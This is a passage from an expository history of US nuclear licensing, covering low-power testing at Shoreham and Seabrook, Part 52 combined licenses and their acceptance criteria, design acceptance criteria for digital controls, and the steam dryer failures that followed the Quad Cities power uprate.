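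A team of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors assessed the plant's readiness in November 1989. Over the next two months, inspectors checked the company's corrective action plan, which had 55 items. Opponents were still unconvinced, and on February 1, 1990, their lawyers wrote to the NRC commissioners about heavy overtime and a large maintenance backlog at a plant that had been shut down for five months by the time of the November inspection. They also said the staff had not shown whether the unfinished jobs mattered for safety.

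The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted the full-power license, and the company raised power in the spring and summer. NRC inspectors who watched the tests between May and August reported two unplanned trips but no significant safety issue. They found that the results either met the acceptance criteria set beforehand or were exceptions that the company had properly evaluated.

### Does a partial permission weigh on the next one?

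The NRC treated a low-power license as a separate safety judgment. Its staff had to make different findings for full power, and a company that had finished low-power tests still needed an emergency plan. Shoreham partly supports this view, because New York was able to close the plant after LILCO had tested it.

At Seabrook, the company learned at 3 percent power that its crew might ignore a written limit and that its managers did not know the limit existed. The low-power license also gave the NRC several months to examine the company's response before deciding whether to allow full power. The faulty valve is a weaker example of the value of early testing, because the company could have found the fault without starting the reactor. Its engineers recommended moving all twelve steam valves at normal temperature and pressure before the next startup, which crews can do with heat from the coolant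 pumps.

The case against early testing is that its costs are certain, while most of its benefits depend on later permission to run at full power. Suppose testing now would save a company $20 million if the plant reaches full power, but would add $60 million to the cost of dismantling it if it does not. If *p* is the chance of reaching full power, testing now saves money on average only when 20*p* is greater than 60(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 75 percent. These figures are invented and leave out the small risk of an accident. New York in effect argued in 1985 that *p* was close to zero at Shoreham.

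The NRC replied that it would have granted the low-power license even after a new calculation of this kind. That position may be defensible for an agency whose main concern is safety, and nobody could estimate *p* with much confidence. But the people who later had to dispose of Shoreham's radioactive parts still bore the cost. A short delay, with a date for reconsidering it, might have been cheaper if a decision on evacuation had been near, but there was little sign of such a decision in 1985.

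It is harder to show that low-power testing made the NRC more willing to grant a full-power license. The agency relaxed its emergency planning rules in 1987, after Shoreham had run at low power. But the change also helped plants that had not started up, such as Seabrook, and the money already spent on construction probably created more pressure than a few weeks of testing.

The clearest effect was on the courts' ability to correct a mistake. At Shoreham, carrying out the tests ended the court challenge to them. The Seabrook ruling, reported in Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1991), came that January, months after the company had raised power. The judges upheld the full-power license but found that the NRC had not adequately explained why it rejected a challenge, based on an emergency exercise at the site, to the low-power license.

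## The combined license and its acceptance criteria, 1989 to 1992

Shoreham and Seabrook were both finished while their owners waited for permission to run them at full power. The NRC wrote Part 52, its newer licensing route, to prevent such waits at future plants. It took effect on May 18, 1989, eight days before Seabrook received its low-power license. Its main tools are the combined license and the ITAAC, the checks that a finished plant must pass before the company loads fuel.

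### Why the NRC moved its decisions forward

In *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a ruling on Part 52, the D.C. Circuit described how, under the older rules, companies and the agency had worked out design and regulation as they went. In its own account, published with the new rules in the Federal Register (1989), the NRC said that many safety questions had stayed open until late in licensing, and that settling them often meant long reviews, delays and changes to finished work. Almost every plant was also one of a kind, so engineers could seldom apply what they had learned at one plant to the next.

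A delay is most expensive once the plant is finished. In a hypothetical case, an owner paying 10 percent a year to finance a $5 billion plant would spend about $42 million for each month it sat idle. Costs on this scale would give opponents leverage even when their objection was weak. They would also put regulators under pressure to let the plant operate despite a serious objection.

After asking Congress for a new licensing law for more than a decade without success, the NRC decided in 1987 to do what it could under the existing law. The resulting rules let a company settle most questions through three kinds of approval. An early site permit covers the location and lasts 10 to 20 years. A design certification approves a standard plant for 15 years, and any number of companies can use it. The combined license joins a design to a site and resolves any remaining questions. A company can apply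 for a combined license without the other two approvals.

Most emergency planning also moved earlier in the process, as the National Governors' Association had recommended in 1987. State and local governments gained no veto, because the NRC kept its 1987 rule on company plans. But the NRC would now hear most of a dispute like the one at Shoreham before the reactor was built.

The NRC acknowledged that licensing was still uncertain under Part 52. The rule moved the uncertainty to the beginning of the process, when a company whose application fails has spent much less.

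### An entry in three parts

Applicants propose the criteria under section 52.47 for a design certification and section 52.80 for a combined license. The NRC then writes the final list into the license. *Subpart C—Combined Licenses*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires the criteria to be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as the license and the law require. Because the criteria must be sufficient, the NRC commits itself, years before anyone runs the tests, to accepting a plant that passes all of them.

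The GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy document for the ABWR gives an example from the standby liquid control system. If the control rods fail to shut down the reactor, this system pumps in a boron solution to stop the chain reaction. One entry, slightly reworded, is as follows:

| Design commitment | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| With both pumps running, the system delivers at least 378 liters of solution a minute at reactor pressures up to 8.72 megapascals | Run both pumps against at least 8.72 megapascals, using the installed controls and power supplies, and inject boron-free water from the storage tank into the reactor | Under those conditions, the two pumps together inject at least 378 liters a minute |

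The required flow is about 100 US gallons (379 liters) a minute at a pressure of about 1,265 psi (8.7 megapascals). A measured flow of 370 liters a minute would fail. A flow of 400 liters a minute against only 7 megapascals would not pass either, because a pump may deliver less against a higher pressure. A good result with a temporary power supply would also not count, since the test must show that the plant's own equipment can do the job.

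Another entry requires each half of the system to pump at least 189 liters a minute around a closed loop at the same pressure. The joint test, at twice that flow, or 378 liters a minute, is still useful because two pumps that each pass alone could fall short together if they share a pipe on the way to the reactor. The pipe resists the larger flow more strongly.

The entry on pump flow has the precision that NRC staff had found lacking in GE's startup criteria. Another entry requires the same system to match the "basic configuration" in a drawing, so an inspector has to decide which differences from the drawing change that configuration.

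### From a test result to permission

The company carries out the tests and sends the NRC a closure notice for each entry, with enough information to show that the plant met the criterion. If it later learns something that materially changes the basis for that conclusion, it must notify the NRC again. Under section 52.99, the NRC must ensure that the company performs the tests, publish the company's notices, and announce which entries its staff accept as complete. Meanwhile, the company can keep building at its own risk.

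In its comments on the rule, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a frequent critic of the NRC, objected that approving work during construction would put that work beyond dispute. The NRC replied in the Federal Register that only its staff would sign off on work during construction, and that the commissioners would make no finding until the plant was complete.

If the plant misses a criterion, the company can fix the problem or ask the NRC to change the criterion. A change requires a license amendment with an opportunity for a hearing. If the criterion comes from a certified design, the company also needs an exemption. A company therefore cannot do with an ITAAC what TVA did at Watts Bar Unit 2, where it revised a criterion on its own authority during a test. But the NRC can put an amendment into effect before any hearing if it finds that the change involves no significant hazard.

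The last steps follow a schedule that counts back from fuel loading. The table combines the deadlines in eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* and section 52.99 with a timeline from NRC slides, and assumes that the agency publishes its notice on the last permitted day:

| Days before scheduled fuel loading | Step |
|---|---|
| 270 | The company tells the NRC when it plans to load fuel |
| 225 | The company explains how it will complete any remaining ITAAC |
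| 180 | The NRC publishes a notice that offers a hearing |
| 120 | Hearing requests are due |
| 95 | Answers to the requests are due |
| 0 | The NRC aims to have decided any issues raised |

A person who wants a hearing must make an initial case that the plant has not met or will not meet a criterion, and that this failure would have specific consequences for operation that undermine reasonable assurance of public safety.

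If the objector proved that the liquid control system's pumps delivered only 370 liters a minute, that would satisfy the first point but not the second. The objector would also have to show why a shortfall of about 2 percent matters, which would probably require an analysis of how fast the boron must enter the core. The company and the reactor's designer are much better placed to do that analysis than a neighbor of the plant.

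The schedule adds to the difficulty. Some tests may not have been run when requests are due, so an objector may have to argue that a test will fail. The notice at 225 days describes the planned methods but gives objectors no results to examine.

If the NRC grants a hearing and has not finished it by the fuel loading date, it can let the plant operate in the meantime, provided it finds that the public would be adequately protected. An objector could therefore win the hearing after the core had become radioactive. New York had faced much the same problem at Shoreham.

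Only objectors have to prove the second point. Under section 52.103(g), the company may not operate the plant until the Commission finds that it meets the acceptance criteria. If the pumps delivered 370 liters a minute instead of the required 378, the company would have to repair them or obtain an amendment, even if nobody could show that the difference was dangerous and nobody had asked for a hearing.

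After the Commission makes the 103(g) finding, the ITAAC no longer bind the company, except for any that are still the subject of a hearing. They are a test for starting operation, and other requirements govern the plant after that.

### What a plant without fuel cannot show

The liquid control test uses water without boron. It can show that the pumps deliver enough liquid, but not that the liquid would stop a chain reaction, because the reactor has no fuel yet. Every check made before fuel loading has a similar limit.

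The NRC says in its guide to startup testing that ITAAC cannot verify how the main steam isolation valves perform at high steam flow, how the plant responds when the turbine suddenly loses its full load, or how the fuel and control rods perform.

Crews can time a steam valve before fuel is loaded, and they can heat some plants with the coolant pumps. But the pumps provide only a small fraction of the reactor's heat, so they cannot produce close to full steam flow. Fast-moving steam pushes on a closing valve, so one that shuts in four seconds without flow may take more or less time with it. Similarly, engineers can time a control rod's movement, but they need neutrons to measure its worth, which is its effect on reactivity.

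The company checks these things in its startup program. Section 52.103 does not require a second Commission finding at 5 percent power or at any later plateau. At Diablo Canyon, however, the Commission had made several decisions between fuel loading and full power. Under a combined license, the most formal and public decision comes before the reactor has produced any heat, and the company normally releases the later hold points itself.

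This arrangement works for questions such as whether workers installed the right pump, because running the reactor would add little to the answer. It works less well for a new core design, because the strongest evidence comes after the opportunity for a hearing has passed.

### The court challenge and the 1992 Act

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an advocacy group that had criticized the proposed rule, challenged Part 52 in the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act gave affected people a right to a hearing on a license. Section 185 required the NRC to find, once a plant was built, that it matched its application and that it would operate in conformity with the Act, including the Act's safety requirements. In Part 52, the NRC treated the second finding as following from the first. If a plant met its acceptance criteria, it would "accordingly"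 comply with the Act.

NIRS argued that this did not follow if important new information had emerged in the meantime. The NRC had partly agreed in its 1988 proposal, which allowed a hearing after construction on significant new information showing a need to change the site or the design. The Nuclear Utility Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), an industry group, responded that nobody would seriously consider ordering a plant on those terms, and the final rule left this hearing out. Anyone with new information could instead petition the NRC to change the license. The agency had to explain a refusal in writing but did not have to hold a hearing.

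On November 2, 1990, a three-judge panel struck down the limits on the final hearing and finding, according to ELR's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1990), a summary from the Environmental Law Reporter. In March 1991, a majority of the D.C. Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case together, as recorded in the court's order, *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991). The full court upheld all of Part 52 on July 17, 1992, the date given in ELR's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1992), but split six to four on the hearing.

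Judge David Sentelle, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Act required a hearing without defining what the hearing had to cover, so the court should accept the NRC's reading if it was reasonable. The agency could settle each issue once, before construction, and rely on the answer later. People could raise new information by petition, and a court could review an unreasonable refusal.

Judge Patricia Wald dissented, using an example that a lawyer for UCS and NIRS had given Congress. In the example, the NRC certifies an untried design in 1991, when nobody plans to build it at any particular site. Ten years later a company applies to build one near Reno, Nevada, and receives a license in 2002. In 2006, with the plant half built, new studies raise safety problems that nobody had considered. Reno residents cannot get a hearing on these problems because the plant matches its license, and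 they had little reason to take part in the 1991 proceeding.

Wald pointed to the court's 1984 ruling on Diablo Canyon, which had held that a chance to ask the NRC to reopen a case was no substitute for a hearing. She also thought the majority had exaggerated what NIRS wanted. Sentelle took the group to be claiming a right to raise every material issue at every hearing, but Wald quoted the group's lawyer conceding that the NRC could refuse to hear anything that someone could have raised earlier. If she was right, the NRC could have met the demand without bringing back the old two-step system.

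The ruling mattered only briefly because both houses of Congress had already approved bills to change the law. Wald wrote that a change this large should come from Congress, not from an agency that had failed to persuade it. The Energy Policy Act, signed in October 1992, added the combined license to the Atomic Energy Act. It limited the hearing before operation to the acceptance criteria, put the two-part burden on objectors and allowed interim operation. The eCFR shows the same burden in Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules.

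### Fixed criteria and later knowledge

Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, another group that commented on the 1988 proposal, said each side in a perfectly fair proceeding would have a 50 percent chance of winning. The NRC replied that opponents who could contest every design issue twice would have a 75 percent chance of stopping a plant, since 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

The NRC's calculation is correct only if the second hearing's result is independent of the first. A competent board that hears the same evidence again should usually reach the same answer, so a repeat hearing would mostly add delay, which is a good reason not to hold one. But a second hearing on new evidence is not a repeat, and the calculation does not apply to it.

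NIRS had argued that the two-step process corrected many problems at existing reactors. The NRC answered that those problems were found because companies had to resolve design issues and make the plant match the design before operating it, which Part 52 also requires. Diablo Canyon gives some support to both sides. PG&E found the wrong drawing outside any hearing, but the NRC then had to reopen the design of a finished plant.

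The agency could order the same thing under Part 52, because it can still impose changes that public safety requires. Opponents would be in a weaker position, because they could not demand a hearing on the design unless the mistake also caused the plant to miss a criterion. If the criterion only required the pipe supports to match the approved drawings, supports built from drawings that used the wrong earthquake load would pass.

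The case for fixing criteria early is that they bind everyone when the pressure is greatest. A company with billions of dollars at stake cannot decide that 370 liters a minute is close enough, and neither can NRC staff. A later Commission that dislikes the plant cannot add a requirement just to delay it. Critics also know years in advance which number to check, and changing it requires a public amendment.

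That case is strong for equipment that engineers understand well, such as a pump. It is weaker for a new kind of plant, whose builders may discover during construction that they should have tested something else. The petition process offers little protection in that situation. The NRC must decide before the affected work begins whether to act immediately, but even if it grants a petition, fuel loading can proceed unless its order takes effect immediately.

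Setting criteria early also depends on having a finished design, because nobody can set a flow rate or a closing time for a system that hasn't been designed. In 1989 the NRC required designers of improved versions of existing reactors to submit essentially the whole plant, apart from parts that depended on the site. The design had to be detailed enough for companies to write specifications for buying and installing equipment. But designers wanted to leave some systems open until closer to construction. For these, the NRC came to accept design acceptance criteria, which set the method for completing the design and leave the result for later.

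## Approving a design method in place of a finished design, from 1992

A design certification lasts 15 years, and a company that uses one may need several more years to build the plant. If GE had chosen every computer and display screen for the ABWR when it applied, the first owner might have had to install obsolete equipment or ask the NRC to change the design. *Requirements for Design Certification Under 10 CFR Part 52* (November 1990), a paper from NRC staff to the commissioners, recommended ways to allow for new technology while keeping plants standardized.

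The following February, the commissioners required an application to describe the design in at least as much depth as the final safety analysis report of a recently licensed plant, except for details that depended on the site or on purchased equipment. By early 1992, neither GE nor Combustion Engineering, which was seeking approval for a pressurized water reactor called System 80+, had supplied the usual detail on instrumentation and controls, the control room, pipe stress or radiation protection.

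Changing technology explained only the first two gaps. Piping technology changes slowly, but engineers can't finish calculating the stress in a pipe until they know which valves and pumps it will connect to, and nobody had bought those yet. The thickness of a radiation shield also depends on the equipment behind it.

The staff could not leave these questions for later, because Part 52 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to settle all safety questions about a design before certifying it. In their guidance, the commissioners had also told the staff not to use ITAAC to reach "a final conclusion on any safety question associated with the design".

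### A safety decision about a process

On February 19, 1992, the NRC staff proposed a solution in SECY-92-053, *Use of Design Acceptance Criteria During 10 CFR Part 52*. In a few areas, they would approve the limits and procedures for completing a design instead of the design itself. Each of these design acceptance criteria had to be objective, meaning that someone could measure it, test it or analyze it with a method approved beforehand. Together, the criteria had to be strict enough that no later detail that met them would change the staff's safety conclusion. The staff could then make that conclusion final before the details existed.

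The criteria would become part of the ITAAC, where an ordinary entry checks the finished plant against its certified design. The *Interim Report on the Use of Design Acceptance Criteria* (1992), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who advise the commissioners, explained that design acceptance criteria instead commit the license holder to a design process and set criteria for milestones along the way.

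The approach was simplest for piping. The staff would examine sample calculations and then approve the method of calculating stress. The license holder would later apply the method to the real pipes, using data for the valves and pumps it had bought. If a heavy valve put too much stress on a pipe, engineers could add a support and recalculate.

For the control room, the staff would approve a minimum list of fixed alarms, displays and controls during certification. The license holder would design the rest under staged criteria. The first stage covered the qualifications of the design team and its procedures for analyzing operators' tasks and trying out new technology. Later stages would include tests with people operating the equipment.

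### Reviewing software in stages

The staff also divided their review of digital instrumentation and controls into two parts. Before certification, they would use block diagrams to check what each system had to do, how it isolated its signals from other systems, and whether a single failure could disable it. After the NRC issued a license, inspectors would check hardware and software development in phases, with an early check of the license holder's procedures and later checks of key steps in the work. The staff acknowledged that the criteria would be general, because several ways of building the system would be acceptable.

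Software engineers commonly divide such work into six stages. The table applies them to an invented program that orders a scram when reactor pressure is too high:

| Stage | Work | What a reviewer would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Assign people, tools and procedures | The people checking the program did not write it |
| Requirements | State what the program must do | A definite pressure limit, a response time and an action if a sensor fails |
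| Design | Divide the program into parts | Some part of the program covers every requirement |
| Code | Write and test each part | The code matches the design, and someone has resolved the errors found in review |
| Integration | Run the parts together on the plant's computers | Signals arrive in time and in the right units |
| Validation | Test the complete system against the requirements | It orders a scram above the limit and not below it |

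Reviewing the stages separately can reveal mistakes that a final test would miss. If the requirements don't cover a failed sensor, programmers can write code that meets all of them, and validation against the same requirements won't reveal the omission. Inspectors could have missed the wrong drawing at Diablo Canyon for the same reason.

In June 1992, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that the first drafts of the criteria for the ABWR did not seem to cover the hardware or how engineers would integrate it with the software. The staff replied that GE's verification and validation program would cover both, and promised to clarify this. Verification checks the product of each stage against the stage before, and validation checks the finished system against its requirements.

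By October, GE had submitted a new version, which the committee reviewed before the staff had. The committee members thought the criteria could become acceptable. In a letter released by the NRC, they suggested specifying certain characteristics of the software at the start of development, because the software would then be much easier to assess later.

### Why a final test was not enough

At a March 1992 meeting with the advisory committee, NRC Chairman Ivan Selin doubted that a finished software design would help the staff much. He argued that reviewers cannot find every trap by reading flow charts and source code, and need to test the actual software (NRC, *Periodic Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 1992, unofficial transcript).

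Tests of software have limits too. If a pump delivers enough water at two nearby pressures, engineers can reasonably expect it to work at the pressures in between. But a program that works correctly at two nearby values may still fail at one between them, because that value can trigger a different instruction.

Testers usually cannot try every combination of inputs either. If a program reads four sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, it can receive about 281 trillion combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about nine years. If the program's output also depends on earlier readings, their order matters and the number of cases is much larger.

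Testers can instead run a random sample of tests. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands, they would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the plant will face, including rare accidents. Reviewers therefore also need evidence of how carefully people wrote and checked the program.

A software error is particularly dangerous when several channels share it. Plants use redundant channels so that one broken part cannot prevent a scram. Suppose any two of four channels can trigger a scram, and each channel has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. The scram fails only if at least three channels fail, which has a probability of about 4 in a billion.

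If all four channels run the same program, they can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause or common-mode failure. A shared error with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling them would make a failed scram about 25,000 times more likely than in the first calculation. Adding a fifth channel with the same program would not protect against this error.

The ABWR criteria therefore required a different kind of backup for the worst common-mode failure of the digital safety system. In September 1992, the staff proposed a separate set of safety-grade displays and controls in the control room. In a letter published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the advisory committee considered the underlying requirement essential but was open to other arrangements. A different backup helps most when its designers have also checked the requirements independently. If both systems have the same wrong pressure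 limit, both will trigger the scram too late.

### Objections from the advisory committee

The committee supported limited use of design acceptance criteria. It wanted a good reason for each use, and it wanted the criteria to be practical and technically unambiguous. Its members disagreed about how much design work GE could reasonably postpone.

Charles Wylie, who had designed power plants for 35 years, said at the March 1992 meeting that reviewers needed to see where pipes, cables and ventilation ducts ran to judge whether a fire, flood or broken pipe would disable safety equipment. GE had originally intended to provide drawings of these routes but later changed its plans. Carlyle Michelson estimated that engineers could do about 95 percent of a design before they needed data on purchased equipment. He thought the staff were letting GE use the last 5 percent as a reason to leave out much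 more. He added that much the same written requirements had existed for 20 years, and engineers had still done some poor work under them.

James Carroll would also have preferred to see the drawings earlier, but he trusted designers to handle fires and floods because they had often done it before. He was less sure that anyone knew how to write meaningful criteria for a control room or a digital protection system. His concern is hard to reconcile with the staff's reason for using the criteria, because engineers have the best case for postponing a design when the technology is new, which is also when they know least about what to require.

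Harold Lewis, a physicist on the committee, thought the NRC should worry less about early detail because its staff examined only a small part of any design and the technology advanced faster than companies could build plants. He compared the approach to a building code, under which builders commit to requirements and have to tear out work that does not meet them. Selin similarly suggested that how far the NRC should rely on a promise depended on how much risk would remain if it did.

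A license holder can follow a good process and still produce a bad design. GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy gives a reason for this concern in the ABWR design document. Its certified descriptions generally leave out design and construction processes, because whether equipment performs its safety function depends on its final condition, not on how it was made. The company makes an exception for the processes covered by these criteria.

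The staff answered that they would approve the required functions first and also require the license holder to test the result, rather than rely on the process alone. This is a good answer for piping, because engineers can calculate the stress in the finished pipes and compare it with a limit. It is weaker for software, because testing covers only a small fraction of the possible cases and the criteria for the process were general.

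The committee also objected to the amount of work left until after certification. In its October letter, it warned of long negotiations between the staff and future license holders and said this seemed contrary to the spirit of Part 52. It thought GE and the staff were overstating the argument about changing technology. Changing technology is a good reason to choose a processor later, but it does not explain why GE could not decide where the major pipes would go.

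Lewis was also concerned about the NRC's independence. The staff were negotiating with industry over both the requirements and the applicants' programs for meeting them. Staff who had helped write a process might later find it harder to conclude that it had failed.

The staff had warned in February that the criteria could lead to more hearing requests, and wider hearings, once a plant was finished. An opponent could challenge an early stage of the software work just before operation, even if the staff and the company had agreed years before that that stage met the criteria. Part 52 was supposed to prevent such late disputes.

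Another concern was that each owner would complete the design differently. Selin expected later owners to copy the first owner's design, because proving that another computer system met the criteria would be expensive. Committee member Chester Siess replied that this could produce four plants with the same weakness. But the NRC could then order the same repair at all four.

### What happened to the criteria

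In January 1994, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that the criteria in all four areas gave the staff a reasonable basis for approving the ABWR. Its *Final Report on the Use of the Design Acceptance Criteria Process* (1994) praised the staff's guide for reviewing control rooms but found nothing equivalent for digital controls. For those, the staff had relied on regulations and standards that mostly predated any significant use of digital technology in reactor safety systems, and several were obsolete or nearly so.

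Even the simpler criteria had some vague wording. The ventilation requirements distinguished rooms that "require infrequent access" from rooms that "seldom require access". After the committee objected, the staff planned to redefine the second group as rooms that workers were not expected to enter for scheduled maintenance or routine checks.

The NRC staff replied to the committee in the *Final Report on the Use of Design Acceptance Criteria (DAC)* (1994), where they defended their review of the digital controls. They said they had balanced existing criteria against rapidly changing technology, and had used standards that industry was already applying to new digital systems at operating plants. But they agreed to update their review plan, largely by collecting criteria they had already used. This would make the requirements easier to find, though older standards that did not fit digital systems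 would still need revision.

The ABWR received final design approval on July 13, 1994 (Federal Register, 1995), and the NRC published the rule certifying the design in May 1997. Later designs used the same approach. GE Nuclear Energy's *ESBWR Design Control Document* (2005), for a newer boiling water reactor, has separate sections on software development, piping, control room design and radiation protection. NRC staff were still using the 1992 definition when Jackson (2008) presented *Design Acceptance Criteria for Digital Instrumentations & Controls* to a group working on how to complete ITAAC.

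By contrast, Westinghouse proposed to rely less on design acceptance criteria when it applied to amend the AP1000 design, which the NRC had certified in 2006. An NRC summary lists the closure of four digital instrumentation items among the changes. As Westinghouse prepared for construction, it needed a finished design to produce construction drawings and specifications for buying equipment. It therefore had a commercial reason to complete the details that the NRC had earlier allowed it to postpone.

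Checking that a license holder had met the criteria also required more judgment than the word "objective" had suggested in 1992. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded in *Closure of Design Acceptance Criteria for New Reactors* (2010) that this work required expertise and judgment. An inspector can compare a pump's flow with a required value, but has to understand a software design to decide whether its developers checked it properly.

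By November 2010, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff had accepted that the criteria might be unnecessary where a design had to be complete to resolve all safety issues. The advisory committee said in a letter published by the NRC that applying this idea systematically would relieve one of its main concerns, about highly integrated systems that affect much of a plant. The commissioners discussed the criteria with the committee that month but gave the staff no new instructions, according to an NRC meeting record. The staff's position still allowed an applicant to postpone details, but only if the NRC could settle the safety questions without them.

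## Power uprates and the steam dryer failures at Quad Cities, 2001 to 2007

Startup tests show how a plant behaves up to its rated thermal power. Its owner can later ask the NRC to raise that limit through a license change called a power uprate. If the NRC agrees, the reactor can run at power levels it has never reached before. At Quad Cities, a plant with two boiling water reactors in Cordova, Illinois, steam vibrations at the new power level damaged steam dryers four times in two years.

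### A higher limit for an old plant

Companies have applied for uprates since the 1970s, according to the NRC's *Status of Power Uprate Applications*. The NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006), section 14.2.1 of the Standard Review Plan for agency staff, divides them into three kinds. The smallest raise power by less than 2 percent and come from measuring the reactor's heat output more accurately, which lets the owner use part of the allowance for measurement error. Stretch uprates raise power by up to about 7 percent and rarely need major changes to the plant. Extended uprates raise it by up to about 20 percent and usually require changes to large equipment outside the reactor, such as turbines and pumps.

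On December 21, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved an extended power uprate for both Quad Cities units, raising each unit's limit by 17.8 percent, from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts thermal. The owner, Exelon, used a GE analysis method that the NRC had already accepted. An advisory committee document published by the NRC listed earlier approvals at Monticello, Hatch and Duane Arnold as precedents.

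A boiling water reactor produces more power by making more steam. If the pressure stays the same, 17.8 percent more steam has to move through the same pipes about 17.8 percent faster.

Steam leaving the reactor vessel passes through the steam dryer, a large stainless steel assembly near the top. The wet steam strikes rows of metal vanes, the water drains back down, and the drier steam goes to the turbine. The dryer isn't needed to prevent or limit an accident, so it has no safety function. But a piece that breaks off can fall into the vessel, or travel down a steam line and jam a valve that does have a safety function.

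The NRC (2004) thought loose parts were very unlikely to prevent a safe shutdown. But it acknowledged that companies and its own staff had paid less attention to parts like the dryer than to major safety equipment when they prepared for uprates.

### Four failures in two years

The NRC (2003) reconstructed the first two failures in a special inspection. Unit 2 reconnected to the grid on March 5, 2002, and finished its power ascension tests nine days later at about 96 percent of its new limit. The steam leaving the dryer contained only 0.03 percent water. That figure stayed steady, and on May 22 the plant's chemists switched from weekly to monthly sampling.

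On June 8, the moisture rose to 0.30 percent. It reached 0.74 percent on June 20, and operators cut power to the old limit. They kept the reactor running until July 11, when they noticed large differences in flow between the steam lines and could no longer be sure that some safety systems would work. Pieces of the dryer had entered the lines.

A quarter-inch cover plate on the dryer had broken from fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated small loads. Exelon concluded that the steam was vibrating at about 180 Hz (cycles per second), which matched the plate's natural frequency, the rate at which it vibrates most readily. Workers fitted half-inch plates, which have a different natural frequency. GE analyzed the area around the break but did not examine in detail how the vibration might affect the rest of the dryer.

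Moisture in the steam stayed at 0.03 percent for months, then rose in the spring of 2003. When a sample on May 1 gave 0.317 percent, the chemists blamed radioactive antimony in the water. This was plausible because the next day's sample gave 0.16 percent, but the readings kept rising. Engineers at the plant assumed that any new damage would resemble the earlier damage, while engineers at Exelon's headquarters suspected a different mechanism that might release larger pieces. The inspectors found that the two groups had talked many times without exploring this difference.

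The engineers did decide in advance that if moisture exceeded 0.35 percent, operators would return to the old power level. They did so on May 28, when a second sample confirmed the rise. After shutting the reactor down in June, they found a crack more than 7 feet long in one of the dryer's outer hoods, along with broken braces. The thicker cover plates from the first repair had not cracked.

GE and Exelon now suspected vibration below 50 Hz, because the flat front of the hood had a natural frequency of 24 Hz. Workers replaced the damaged sections with one-inch plate and welded on stiffeners, which raised the frequency to 67 Hz. GE calculated that the highest stress in the original half-inch plate would fall from 16,700 to 1,150 psi. Doubling the lower figure to account for vibration, then quadrupling the result for the joints between thick and thin plate, gave 9,200 psi, still low enough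 to avoid fatigue. The inspectors accepted the repair for at least the rest of the fuel cycle, although Exelon was still looking for the cause.

In late October 2003, the same signs appeared at Unit 1. Its dryer had lost a piece of metal about 6.5 by 9 inches. Workers never found the piece, but marks on a pump suggested it had passed through the pump and settled at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Vibration had also damaged a relief valve and pipe supports. Exelon repaired the equipment, evaluated the risk from the missing metal, and restarted the reactor on November 29.

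In March 2004, after about eight months at uprated power, Unit 2's steam dryer had new cracks, some of them at the stiffeners from the 2003 repair. The NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon on Quad Cities Unit 2* (2004) lists ten staff concerns. Exelon had checked its latest repairs against a steady load, although vibration had caused the damage. It had also worked backward from the cracks to find a load big enough to cause them, which did not reveal the biggest load the dryer might face. The staff said Exelon was still relying on "questionable analyses". Both units ran at their old power levels from early 2004 until they had new dryers in mid-2005.

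The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Snap, Crackle, Pop* (2004) called the uprate an experiment and quoted Exelon's finding that the industry lacked experience with this kind of failure. That is a fair description of Quad Cities, though dryer cracks were not new, since industry representatives told the NRC that some plants had found them early in their operation.

### How slightly faster steam can cause a much larger load

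The vibration began in the short pipes that connect the main steam lines to relief and safety valves. While a valve is closed, its pipe is a dead end. Steam flowing past the opening forms eddies, or vortices, at a frequency of

f = St × U/D

where U is the steam's speed, D is the diameter of the side pipe, and St is the Strouhal number, which engineers find by experiment for each shape of opening. The steam inside the dead end has its own resonant frequency of about c/4L, where c is the speed of sound in steam and L is the length of the pipe. When the two frequencies match, each new eddy reinforces the pressure wave in the pipe. The wave grows and travels through the steam line to the dryer.

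Suppose a side pipe is 0.8 meters long and 0.15 meters wide, the speed of sound is 490 meters per second, and the Strouhal number is 0.4. The pipe resonates at 490/(4 × 0.8), or about 153 Hz. If steam at the old power limit passes the pipe at 50 meters per second, the eddies form at 133 Hz, safely below resonance.

The table shows what happens as power rises if the force of the eddies grows with the square of the steam's speed and the pipe multiplies this force by 1/√((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²). Here r is the eddy frequency divided by 153 Hz, and ζ is the damping, set at 0.01 because little in the pipe absorbs the sound. All these values are invented.

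| Power (% of old limit) | Steam speed (m/s) | Eddy frequency (Hz) | Pressure load (old limit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.0 | 133 | 1 |
| 105 | 52.5 | 140 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 55.0 | 147 | 3.5 |
| 115 | 57.5 | 153 | 16 |
| 117.8 | 58.9 | 157 | 6 |

Without resonance, the load at 117.8 percent would be only about 1.4 times the old one. In a real steam line, the pressure wave also synchronizes the eddies with itself, so strong vibration can continue over a range of speeds. The highest load in the example comes before full power, so a crew that measured only at full power would miss it.

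Quad Cities' decades of operation at its old power limit provided little evidence of how the dryer would perform at higher power, because the steam had never moved fast enough to reach the resonance. Success at other uprated plants was also weak evidence, since GE's scale-model tests showed that small changes in steam line layout could shift the resonant frequencies and change the strength of the vibration.

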